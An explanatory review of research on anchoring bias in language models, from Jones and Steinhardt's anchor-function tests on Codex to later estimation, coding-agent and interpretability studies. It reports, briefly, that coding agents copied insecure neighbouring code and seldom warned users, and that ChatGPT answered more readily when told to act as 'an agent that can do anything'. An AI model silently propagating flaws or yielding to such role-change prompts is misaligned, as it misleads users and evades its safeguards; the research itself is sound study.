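# Anchoring bias in large language models: Jones and Steinhardt and later studies

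## What is anchoring, and how did Jones and Steinhardt test code models for it?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward a number or example they saw earlier. Psychologists class it as a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from good reasoning. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, also give answers that depend on the text before the question. In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, researchers at UC Berkeley, used anchoring to predict mistakes that code-writing models would make. Other researchers have since asked whether models' estimates, scores and forecasts shift in a similar way.

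### The human experiments

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked about a percentage, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Each subject first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65, even though the number had no bearing on the answer. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

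Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product, which one group saw as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, respectively, and the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by too little.

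Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to measure the anchoring effect. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities without any anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other subjects, who judged whether the anchor was above or below the true value before giving their estimate. Because the anchors were at the same percentiles for every question, the researchers could pool results from questions about rivers, mountains and populations. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles.

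The usual measure of the pull is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate under the high anchor − estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answer moved as far as the anchor did. The index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62, for the Mississippi question and 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36, for the wheel of fortune. Because the index compares two anchors, it does not show whether the high or the low one had the larger effect. Measuring that requires a control condition, which is the same question with no anchor.

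The index also can't be used to determine whether anyone made a mistake. The number on the wheel was an irrelevant anchor. It carried no information about the answer, so any movement toward it was an error. A market price or an expert's estimate is an informative anchor, and a sensible person should move toward it, though it is often hard to say how far. An index of 0.4, which is a failure when the number came from a wheel, may therefore reflect good judgement when the number came from someone who measured the river. Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchors fall somewhere in between, because a subject could reasonably assume that an experimenter would not ask about an absurd number.

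### The anchor functions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of each possible next token from its context, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. It then picks a token, adds it to the context, and repeats.

Anything in the context can therefore affect the answer, and in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) looked for a way to predict how. Most testing found only individual errors, but they wanted to find kinds of error. Code suited this purpose because tests settle whether a program is right, while the range of programs a model might write has no limit. They started with a known human bias and used it to guess how a model might fail. They then changed the prompt in a way that left the task the same but ought to provoke that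 failure, and checked whether accuracy fell. Finally, they checked whether the output contained the specific feature they had predicted. This last check provides the strongest evidence for their guess, because many kinds of irrelevant text might lower a model's accuracy, but few would lead it to include one particular loop in its answers.

Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex, a model from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI trained further on public code, and CodeGen, a smaller model from the software company Salesforce. Both models always output the most probable next token, so each prompt had one answer. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Each task has a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a description in English with examples, a reference solution and tests. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every test.

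In the anchoring experiment the prompt opened with an anchor function, a piece of code that starts like the correct solution and then goes wrong. One HumanEval problem asks for a function called `common`, which should return the elements that two lists share. Its anchor function looked like this:

```
def common(l1, l2):           # the problem's signature
    ret = set()               # correct line
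    for e1 in l1:             # correct line
        for var in [l1, l2]:  # faulty "print-var" lines start here
            print(var)
```

Below it stood the real problem with its description, followed by the same two correct lines. Codex had to carry on from there, and it wrote:

```
        for var in [l1, l2]:  # the anchor's loop again
            if e1 in var:     # new
                ret.add(e1)   # as in the reference solution
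    return sorted(ret)
```

This code looks plausible but is wrong, because every `e1` comes from the first list, so the condition always holds and the function returns that whole list. Given the lists 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, it would return all four numbers in the first list instead of 2 and 3. Codex took the loop from the anchor and most of the rest from something close to the correct solution.

A different set of anchor functions ended in "add-var" lines, which join all the inputs together as text, store the result as `tmp` and return it. There the mark to look for was `return tmp`. Jones and Steinhardt also varied the number of correct lines from zero to eight, and dropped any problem whose whole solution would then have appeared in the prompt. That left 127 problems at one line and only 47 at eight. For the print-var anchors, Jones and Steinhardt give these percentages:

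| Correct lines supplied | Codex accuracy, no anchor | Codex accuracy, anchor | CodeGen accuracy, no anchor | CodeGen accuracy, anchor | Codex answers with the anchor's loop | Codex answers copying the whole anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 60.6 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 47.9 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 53.8 | 35.4 | 32.3 | 14.1 |
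| 6 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |
| 8 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 46.7 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

With one correct line in the prompt, the anchor cut Codex's accuracy from 47.2% to 29.9%, or from 60 solved problems to 38. With eight, it cut accuracy from 70.2% to 57.4%, a difference of only six problems out of 47. With no correct lines, Codex solved slightly more of the 164 problems with the anchor (56) than without it (54). Jones and Steinhardt write that the anchor functions "consistently" lower accuracy. That is true for CodeGen in every row, but for Codex with print-var anchors it is true only when the prompt contains at least one correct line.

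The answers contained the predicted marks of the anchors. With one to eight correct lines in the prompt, 32% to 61% of Codex's answers contained the anchor's loop, and 14% to 39% copied the anchor function outright. The remaining answers with the loop blended the anchor with something else, like the one above. Such blends were more common with the add-var anchors, where `return tmp` appeared in 26% to 45% of Codex's answers and a full copy in at most 12%. CodeGen blended less with the print-var anchors. At eight lines, 64% of its answers had the loop and 55% were full copies. Up to 11% of Codex's answers included the loop and still passed all the tests.

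Jones and Steinhardt also tested whether the effect arose because the anchor function and the function to complete had the same name. They added a 1 to the first name and a 2 to the second, then ran Codex again. Its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 26.8% with one correct line and from 70.2% to 56.5% with eight. These drops were similar to the earlier ones, so the shared name did not cause the effect. Jones and Steinhardt call the two sets of results nearly identical, which is fair for accuracy, but renaming the functions increased outright copying of the print-var anchors from 39.4% to 48.0% with one correct line and from 7.3% to 20.6% with no correct lines.

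### GPT-3 and the Mississippi

Jones and Steinhardt also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, on Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. They used 14 of the 15, leaving out the number of bars in Berkeley because they could find no reliable answer. They set the anchors 20% or 50% above and below the true value. For example, they told the model that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles, then asked for its length.

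With the 50% anchors, 12 of the 28 answers moved toward the anchor, three moved away, four did not move and nine were gibberish. With the 20% anchors, the counts were eight, three, three and fourteen. Across both anchor sizes, 41% of the answers were gibberish. More of the readable answers moved toward the anchor than away from it, but the numbers are very small. The counts also cover only the direction of each move, not its distance, so they can't be used to calculate an anchoring index.

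A deeper problem with the design is that these anchors were informative. Subjects in the 1995 study had to judge whether a number was too high or too low, whereas GPT-3 received a true statement about the answer. If its unprompted estimate for the river was 800 miles, it should raise that estimate on learning that the river is longer than 1,000. If its estimate was already 2,300, it has little reason to lower it, and a move toward 1,000 looks more like anchoring. The published counts don't separate these two cases. However, the revised estimate matched the anchor exactly 67% of the time, even though the prompt had ruled that value out, which suggests something other than sensible updating. Using fixed percentages also produced some odd prompts, such as the 50% anchors for the year of the telephone's invention, which were 938 and 2814.

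The most alarming result in Jones and Steinhardt's paper came from a test of attribute substitution, not anchoring. Attribute substitution is the human habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one, and they predicted that Codex would make a similar error when asked for programs that delete every file importing all of several named software packages. With one or two packages, Codex got 90% of the prompts right. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs deleted files they should have kept, typically any file that imported just one of the packages. In a milder test of the same idea, they asked for a function that adds its inputs but has a misleading name, such as `product_plus_2`. Codex solved under 5% of these tasks, though it had solved all of them without the misleading name. Another experiment drew on the availability heuristic, people's reliance on whatever comes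 easily to mind. Codex was right half the time on tasks such as squaring numbers and then adding them, but 17% of the time when the order was reversed, probably because programmers square first far more often.

### Anchoring, or just more of the same?

A sceptic will say that these results can be explained without psychology. Codex and CodeGen learned to predict the next token of human-written code, which is repetitive, so they tend to repeat a loop that appears in the prompt.

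Some of the evidence fits that reading very well. In an experiment modelled on the framing effect (people's sensitivity to how a question is put), Jones and Steinhardt placed before each problem an unrelated function whose body was a single useless line, such as `pass` or `return False`. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and 62% to 93% of its answers repeated the line word for word, which is little more than copying. The top two rows of the anchoring table also fit. The share of answers with the anchor's loop rises from 13% with no correct lines in the prompt to 61% with one. With no correct lines, the model starts writing just after an English description that the anchor function lacks. With one, it starts just after a line that also occurs in the anchor function, and the obvious continuation is whatever came next there.

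Jones and Steinhardt concede much of this. They remark that "optimizing likelihood could be at odds with human intent", because on GitHub, the source of much of the training code, a function that follows an empty function may well be empty too. They still count such output as an error, since someone who asked for the shared elements of two lists gets a program that doesn't work.

The reply that the models are continuing a pattern is sound as far as it goes, but it is compatible with anchoring. Pattern continuation is an account of how the models produce their output, while anchoring, as used here, is a prediction about which wrong outputs will appear. The blended answers do not settle the matter, since a model that chooses one token at a time could follow the anchor for a line and then depart from it. The experiment cannot show that Codex did anything like what Tversky and Kahneman describe,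 which is starting from a value and adjusting too little. Jones and Steinhardt do not need it to, because they treat human beings as a source of hypotheses about models, and anchoring proved useful as one such hypothesis.

### Faulty code in newer models' context

Codex, CodeGen and this version of GPT-3 are now outdated, and nobody appears to have rerun the anchor-function experiment on their successors. Several groups have studied the related question of whether newer models repeat faulty code from their context.

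An early study, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), tested a smaller version of CodeGen. The model passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it was given a sound beginning to complete, but only 3.1% of the time when the beginning contained a potential bug, which is worse than the 9.3% it managed with no beginning at all. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) found a smaller effect when models adapt existing code to a new setting. Bugs in the supplied code lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 23.16% on average, and the models did worse than if they had written the code from scratch. *Comment Traps* (2025) gave the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor faulty commented-out code, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. The assistants then wrote more defective code, and not simply by copying. Explicitly telling them to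 ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

A similar effect appears in models that reason at length before they answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who link their work to human anchoring, gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a fresh solution. On a test of reasoning about code, one failed attempt lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 89% to 81%, and that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 61% to 42%. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not remove the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can be compared piece by piece, the new solutions were closer in structure to the failed ones than solutions written without seeing a failed attempt were, a result similar to Codex's blends. The effect was smaller in stronger models. On one set of competition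 mathematics problems, GPT-5 went from 88.75% to 88.13% with one failed attempt, though on another it lost six points.

Not every result shows models being pulled toward the code they are given. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave three models from the GPT-5 family faulty programming contest entries to repair. The models solved more problems from scratch than by repair. The faulty code may have held them back, but the repair prompt also told them to change as few lines as possible, which alone could have prevented some solutions. The models also tended to change more lines than the human programmers had, and sometimes discarded the old program entirely.

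When a model writes a bug, the bug may come from its training data rather than the prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) raises the possibility that models memorise buggy code in training, and *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that models reproduced buggy versions of code more often than fixed ones, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version.

The cleanest recent evidence comes from a study that avoids this problem by holding the task and the model fixed and changing only the code nearby. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that explore a project's files and edit them with little supervision. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once left a memory-safety flaw, removed the code, and asked the agents to write it again. Similar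 code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. All five agents did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure.

Sun and colleagues also used a separate set of 96 web-application tasks that agents could complete without looking at the neighbouring programs, which allowed a control condition with no neighbours. Insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Neighbours with flaws that could not arise in the task made little consistent difference. The newer agents seem to respond mainly to code relevant to the task, whereas Codex in 2022 repeated `return False` from an unrelated function.

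In the terms used for numerical anchoring, the existing code is an informative anchor because it usually shows how a project wants things done. Following it helps when it is good, but the agents have trouble telling good code from bad. In the C and C++ tasks, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every agent but did not close it for any. In the web tasks, compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, the same warning reduced both the harm of insecure neighbouring code and the benefit of secure neighbouring code. Ignorance does not explain why the agents repeat flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar flawed code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. They seldom warned the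 user without being asked. A separate review might catch many of these flaws, although *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that anchors also sway models that check code for vulnerabilities.

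## Do language models shift their numerical estimates toward a number they have seen?

Jones and Steinhardt tested GPT-3 with informative anchors, and their test did not produce an anchoring index. Since 2023, researchers have run several tests closer to the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which the anchor carries no information about the answer. Some found that anchors shifted models' estimates as much as they shift people's, while others found no effect. Much of the disagreement is explained by how much information the model already had about the question and how the prompt described the number.

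### The bartender's books

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to think of a random number between 10 and 20, report it as X, judge whether John, a bartender living in Memphis, had more or fewer than X books in his house, and then give the exact number of books. The high-anchor condition used a range of 100 to 200 instead. The researchers ran each version 30 times, always in a fresh chat so that nothing carried over from earlier trials. They also gave an almost identical prompt to 60 people recruited online, 30 in each condition.

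| Respondents | Mean estimate, anchor 10–20 | Mean estimate, anchor 100–200 | Approximate anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20.83 | 105.97 | 0.63 |
| People | 22.50 | 80.50 | 0.43 |

The index here assumes the random numbers averaged 15 and 150, the midpoints of the two ranges, which gives ChatGPT an index of (105.97 − 20.83) ÷ (150 − 15), or about 0.63. For both ChatGPT and people, the gap between the high and low conditions was far too large to be chance. It is much less clear whether ChatGPT was more susceptible than people, because ChatGPT's and people's estimates in the high condition did not differ significantly (p = 0.06). Suri and colleagues also briefly tested GPT-4, with five trials per condition, and got means of 22.0 and 94.33. Five whole numbers cannot average 94.33, so some trials may not have produced a usable answer.

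This is a large effect, but it comes from a single, unusual question. Nobody can know how many books John owns, so no answer is wrong. There was also no control condition.

The choice of question matters too. Suri and colleagues tried Boston, New York and San Francisco before settling on Memphis. They dropped the first three because ChatGPT started reasoning about the city, such as by pointing out that Boston has many universities, and they dropped professors and doctors for similar reasons. When they gave no details about the person, ChatGPT asked for more information. Even with the details, it was more willing to answer if told to pretend to be "an agent that can do anything". The final question gave ChatGPT very little to go on apart from the anchor, though these were sensible steps toward a usable experiment and the researchers disclosed them.

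ChatGPT also produced the anchor itself. Suri and colleagues asked for a random number so that the anchor would carry less information, which makes the design similar to the wheel of fortune in that respect. But the experimenters chose the range. Someone who hears "between 100 and 200" and is then asked about books might reasonably guess that the range is related to books. The human participants could have made the same guess, so this problem affects both rows of the table.

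Suri and colleagues were mainly interested in what the result might reveal about people. Psychologists usually explain heuristics by mental processes such as saving effort or disliking losses, which Suri and colleagues believe ChatGPT lacks. If it shows the effects anyway, patterns in language may be enough to produce them, and might also contribute to them in people. They offer this as a possibility to investigate, and the data support little more than that, because similar averages on one question can have different causes and ChatGPT's training text presumably included descriptions of anchoring experiments. Training can also remove an effect. In early trials, ChatGPT consistently failed the Linda problem, a famous puzzle about probability. Suri described the failure in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly.

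### Different set-ups, different answers

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) reported in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 showed no anchoring. They tested it with questions about the lengths of sequences, and some variants showed no effect or a reversed one. They also could not replicate an earlier report of anchoring in GPT-3. Their failure to find anchoring is some evidence that it was absent, because the same study did find four other psychological effects, including priming, in which seeing a related word makes a word easier to recognise.

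Shaki and colleagues ran into two problems that affect all such experiments. First, GPT-3 assigns the same probabilities to the same prompt every time, so testing one model is like testing one person. They varied the wording of each question to get more data. Second, GPT-3 was so certain of some answers that no manipulation could have shifted them. For example, they had to make a direct comparison of two single-digit numbers harder before they could measure any effect.

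Later studies mostly find some movement toward the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and averaged a set of candidate answers weighted by the probability each model gave them. Higher anchors generally raised this average, though by very different amounts, and Llama-2-7B sometimes moved the other way. The median shift was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The paper warns against using these figures to compare susceptibility, since the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from many. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that anchoring was the only bias tested that on average moved answers in the same direction as in humans, based on five anchoring questions.

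How much can the choice of set-up change the conclusion? Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one anchoring test in every combination of the following choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
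| Delivery of the anchor | In a comparison question, embedded, or incidental |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Kept or removed |

Combining these gives 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers move away from the anchor, to above 1, where they move further than the anchor does. Vaccaro puts the usual human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by picking the right models, prompts and questions, and the experiment would look reasonable in each case. A researcher could even claim to have confirmed the effect in three models from different families after selecting those three from a larger set.

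Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. It is also hard to tell from the extremes of a range how common they are. Dropping outliers is a matter of taste, but the choice of model and question is not arbitrary, because models differ and a model may know the answer to one question and not to another. If knowledge affects anchoring, the index should vary from question to question. Vaccaro's illustration weakens any general claim, based on a handful of prompts, that language models do or do not anchor. Suri and colleagues' index of 0.63 would be one point on such a curve.

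### When the anchor is the only clue

A more basic objection to these tests is that moving toward an informative anchor can be good judgement, and a respondent with no other information may do well to use whatever number is supplied.

A little arithmetic shows when the objection holds. Suppose that an answer is a weighted average of the anchor and the estimate the model would have given without it:

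answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

If the high and low anchors have the same weight w, the two answers differ by w times the difference between the anchors, so w is the anchoring index. Under this assumption, the bartender results imply that without an anchor ChatGPT would have guessed about 31 books and people about 28. ChatGPT and people would then have started from nearly the same estimate but given the anchor different weights.

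Statistics supplies a standard rule for what w should be when someone combines two independent estimates:

w = V(own) ÷ (V(own) + V(anchor))

Here V(own) is the variance of the errors in one's own estimate, which is large for someone who knows little, and V(anchor) is the same for the anchor. For a random number V(anchor) is in effect infinite, so w should be 0 however little the model knows. For a number from an informed source, it depends on what the model knows:

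| What the model knows | Sensible index, random number | Sensible index, number from an informed source |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0 | 0 |
| Roughly the answer | 0 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | Close to 1 |

A high index therefore clearly shows bias only when the model has reason to treat the number as random. If the model has already learned the answer, no anchor should change its estimate, so an index of 0 is not evidence of good judgement.

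In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to estimate general-knowledge quantities and quantities for invented commodities. On the known facts, the median anchoring index was exactly 0.000 in all six versions of the test. On the invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less returned the anchor. Bose gives the human figure as about 0.49.

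The six versions of the prompt varied in two ways. The first was whether the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. A model might produce textbook results because it recognises a textbook experiment, and GPT-OSS-120B did something like this in the same study's conformity test, where scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model went along with them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never otherwise. Naming the study had much less effect on anchoring. The index stayed at zero for known facts and rose slightly for invented quantities, from 0.951 to 1.010. The second variation was a one-sentence personality. Describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded lowered the index for invented quantities only a little, to 0.901 when the prompt did not name the study.

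These results are what the rule above prescribes for someone who remembers facts perfectly and has no information about invented goods. Bose likewise writes that the anchor is the only information in a prompt about an invented quantity, and that using it is "arguably the rational use of the sole available signal". The anchor may not have been the only information, though. In 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave a figure many orders of magnitude higher, so it must have had some expectation about what was plausible.

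Bose concludes that the model lacks the middle ground seen in people, who give an anchor partial weight when they have partial knowledge. The experiment cannot show this, because it had no questions on which the model had partial knowledge. Bose proposes using such questions to separate bias from reasonable use of evidence. They would fill in the middle row but could not separate the two on their own, because a sensible respondent would also rely less on the anchor as its knowledge grew. An index of 0.5 on a quantity the model partly knows could be too high, too low or correct, depending on how trustworthy the source is. A number that the prompt describes as random avoids this problem, because the correct weight is then zero.

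Both of Bose's main results come from a single model, but Bose cites Pagliaro (2026), who tested eight models and also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. Pagliaro found that for most biases, the wording of the prompt added more uncertainty than chance variation between answers did, which fits the spread in Vaccaro's results.

### The same number, random or reliable

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the same numbers as both random and reliable anchors. The main experiment used 50 questions with factual answers, 30 of them from SynAnchors, the dataset introduced in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), and 20 newly written. For each question, Jhang multiplied and divided the true value by 1.5 to get a high and a low anchor. Besides a control, there were two conditions. In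 one, Jhang told the model that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. In the other, Jhang attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source".

Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that questions about large and small quantities count equally. For example, if the true value is 1,000, the anchors are 1,500 and 667, and answers of 1,200 and 833 would give an index of ln(1,200 ÷ 833) ÷ ln(1,500 ÷ 667), or 0.45.

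| Model | Index, random number | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.030 | 0.429 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.019 | 0.490 |

Both models' estimates barely changed with the number when it was random, but changed by almost half as much as the number did when it was supposed to be reliable. In a separate experiment on everyday decisions, a recommendation from an adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances shifted the two models' judgements by about 50 percentage points, while randomly assigned labels and default options shifted them by less than 1.5 points.

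Jhang preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the main data. Vaccaro recommends preregistration because there are so many possible ways to set up an experiment. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that it is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that it is needed precisely because cheap experiments make it easy to keep trying until one gives the desired result.

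Jhang's plan included a trial run to screen for answers the models already knew. If at least 80% of a model's answers without an anchor were within 5% of the truth, that model's anchoring results would count only as description, not as a formal test of a hypothesis. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the threshold exactly, with 16 answers out of 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 70%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran with its reasoning switched off, got 15%.

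The screening matters because an index near zero could mean that the models knew the answers. That can't fully explain the result, because numbers presented as reliable did shift the models' estimates on the same questions. But the average probably combines two kinds of question. Errors on the 20 newly written ones were close to zero, which suggests that the models mostly knew those answers. If those questions contributed nothing to the index, the other 30 would have averaged about 0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the reliable source, but only about −0.05 and 0.03 with the random number. So the random number seems to have had little effect even on questions where the reliable source shifted the models' estimates.

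Jhang's result is the best evidence so far that current models can tell a worthless number from a useful one. But Jhang could have missed a small effect, and an average near zero could also hide shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. The result may not extend to small models, because Qwen3-8B's answers varied more and depended more on the condition than those of the other two models. Qwen3-8B also differed from them in knowledge and in its use of reasoning, however, so its size may not be the reason.

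With the reliable source, the index measures how much the model relied on the description of the source, so a high index doesn't mean that the answers were good. Every anchor was off by a factor of 1.5, so a model that followed it away from a correct answer became less accurate.

The drop from ChatGPT's 0.63 in 2023 to the near-zero indices of 2026 doesn't show that models have stopped anchoring, because the two experiments differ too much. ChatGPT was guessing at something unknowable, while the newer models often knew the answers to Jhang's questions. Suri and colleagues' number also came from a range that could itself be taken as a hint. It would be fairer to ask a current model the bartender question, with a number that the prompt attributes to a random-number generator.

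Jhang's prompts also stated that the number was random, which contributed to the result. Jhang therefore describes the result as sensitivity to the stated source and does not claim that the models are immune to unlabeled numbers. In ordinary use, an order number or a figure left over from an earlier question has no such label, and the model has to determine whether it is relevant. Vaccaro's incidental anchors are closer to ordinary use, but the published range of results combines them with anchors presented in the other two ways.

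## What makes a model more or less susceptible, and what reduces the effect?

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that an irrelevant anchor shifted a model's answer less when the model was more confident in that answer beforehand, whether or not the answer was correct. Low initial confidence can therefore help predict which answers an anchor is likely to shift.

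### Certainty and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments. One asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The low-anchor version begins with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 64. In the high-anchor version the machine stops on 79, and the control condition has no slot machine.

Instead of letting the models write an answer, the researchers computed the probability that each model gave to nine candidate answers, in this case ages from 64 to 79. They measured how much the anchor changed these probabilities with the total variation distance:

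total variation distance = ½ × sum of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|

Suppose three candidate answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the anchor changes these to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.2. A fifth of the probability has moved from the first answer to the third. A model's certainty is its highest probability in the control condition, which is 0.6 here.

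The six models were three versions each of Llama, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen, with 7 billion. The versions were a base model, trained only to predict text; an instruction-tuned model, also trained to follow requests; and a distilled model, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Across all six, distance was about 0.04 lower for each standard deviation increase in certainty. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference (p = 0.48). The main results held when they repeated the analysis with 99 questions.

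This fits Bose's finding of no anchoring on known facts, if the model was certain of those facts. It also suggests that Jhang, when screening for answers the models already knew, should have checked how certain the models were as well as whether they were correct.

Arithmetic explains part of the link. An anchor that doubles the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 67% if the model is undecided, but only from 5% to just under 10% if the model is nearly sure of another answer. The experiment's design may also partly explain the result for accuracy, because all nine candidate answers lay between the two anchors and no model could be far wrong about Gandhi's age.

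Owusu and Feldman also report that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pooled the models, the link was negligible in the base models and clear in the others. Within model families, however, the link was about equally strong in the base and instruction-tuned Llama models, while in Qwen it was much stronger after instruction tuning but slightly weaker after distillation. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express certainty on different scales, which hides the link when their results are combined. Post-training may therefore strengthen the pooled link more by making certainty comparable between models than by making it protective.

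High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones, most of all at medium certainty. However, the total variation distance ignores direction. In the example above, a change to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 would also give 0.2, even if the anchor were the third answer, whose probability had not risen. Owusu and Feldman therefore checked direction separately. In the base models, estimates moved toward the anchor at least 92% of the time, whether it was high or low. In the instruction-tuned models, estimates moved toward high anchors 78% to 86% of the time, but toward low anchors only 64% of the time for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The effect of low anchors on the instruction-tuned Qwen therefore looks more like general instability than anchoring.

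### Inside the model

A model processes a prompt in layers, each of which computes internal values for every token. Activation patching tests which of these values matter by copying some of them from one run of the model into another. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang and colleagues applied it to an instruction-tuned Llama model with 32 layers. They first ran a prompt normally. They then ran it again and disrupted the answer by adding noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original values for one token at one layer. The closer the output came to that of the first run, the more those values mattered.

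Restoring the anchor-related tokens helped only in layers before the middle of the model, and usually no more than restoring the subject of the question did. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, but their evidence is thin because it comes from ten questions chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. The anchor's influence may also have passed by the later layers to the position where the model writes its answer, in which case patching the anchor's own position would miss it.

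Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the connections between components instead. They turned 100 questions into multiple-choice form and replaced the slot machine's number with a string of X's in the control condition. They used an approximation to patching to rank the connections in four Qwen and Llama models by how much each contributed to the anchor answer's gain relative to the correct one. To test a ranking, they kept the top connections at their control values, set everything else to its anchored values, and measured how much of the control behaviour returned. The best method for ranking connections scored 0.915 to 0.971, where 1 is full recovery. Methods that ranked whole components scored no higher than 0.72, which suggests that no single "anchoring component" is responsible.

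Low and high anchors use much the same pathways within one model. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and pathways found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Pathways carried over less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections from the base Qwen model recovered 92% of its control behaviour, but the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

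The pathways may not hold across model families. The important connections were in Llama's early layers but in Qwen's middle and late layers, so the shallow-layer effect that Huang and colleagues reported may be specific to Llama. Owusu and colleagues did not test whether pathways from one family work in the other. Their behavioural results also complicate the earlier finding about high anchors, because in the multiple-choice format low anchors shifted the instruction-tuned Llama's average answer more than high ones did.

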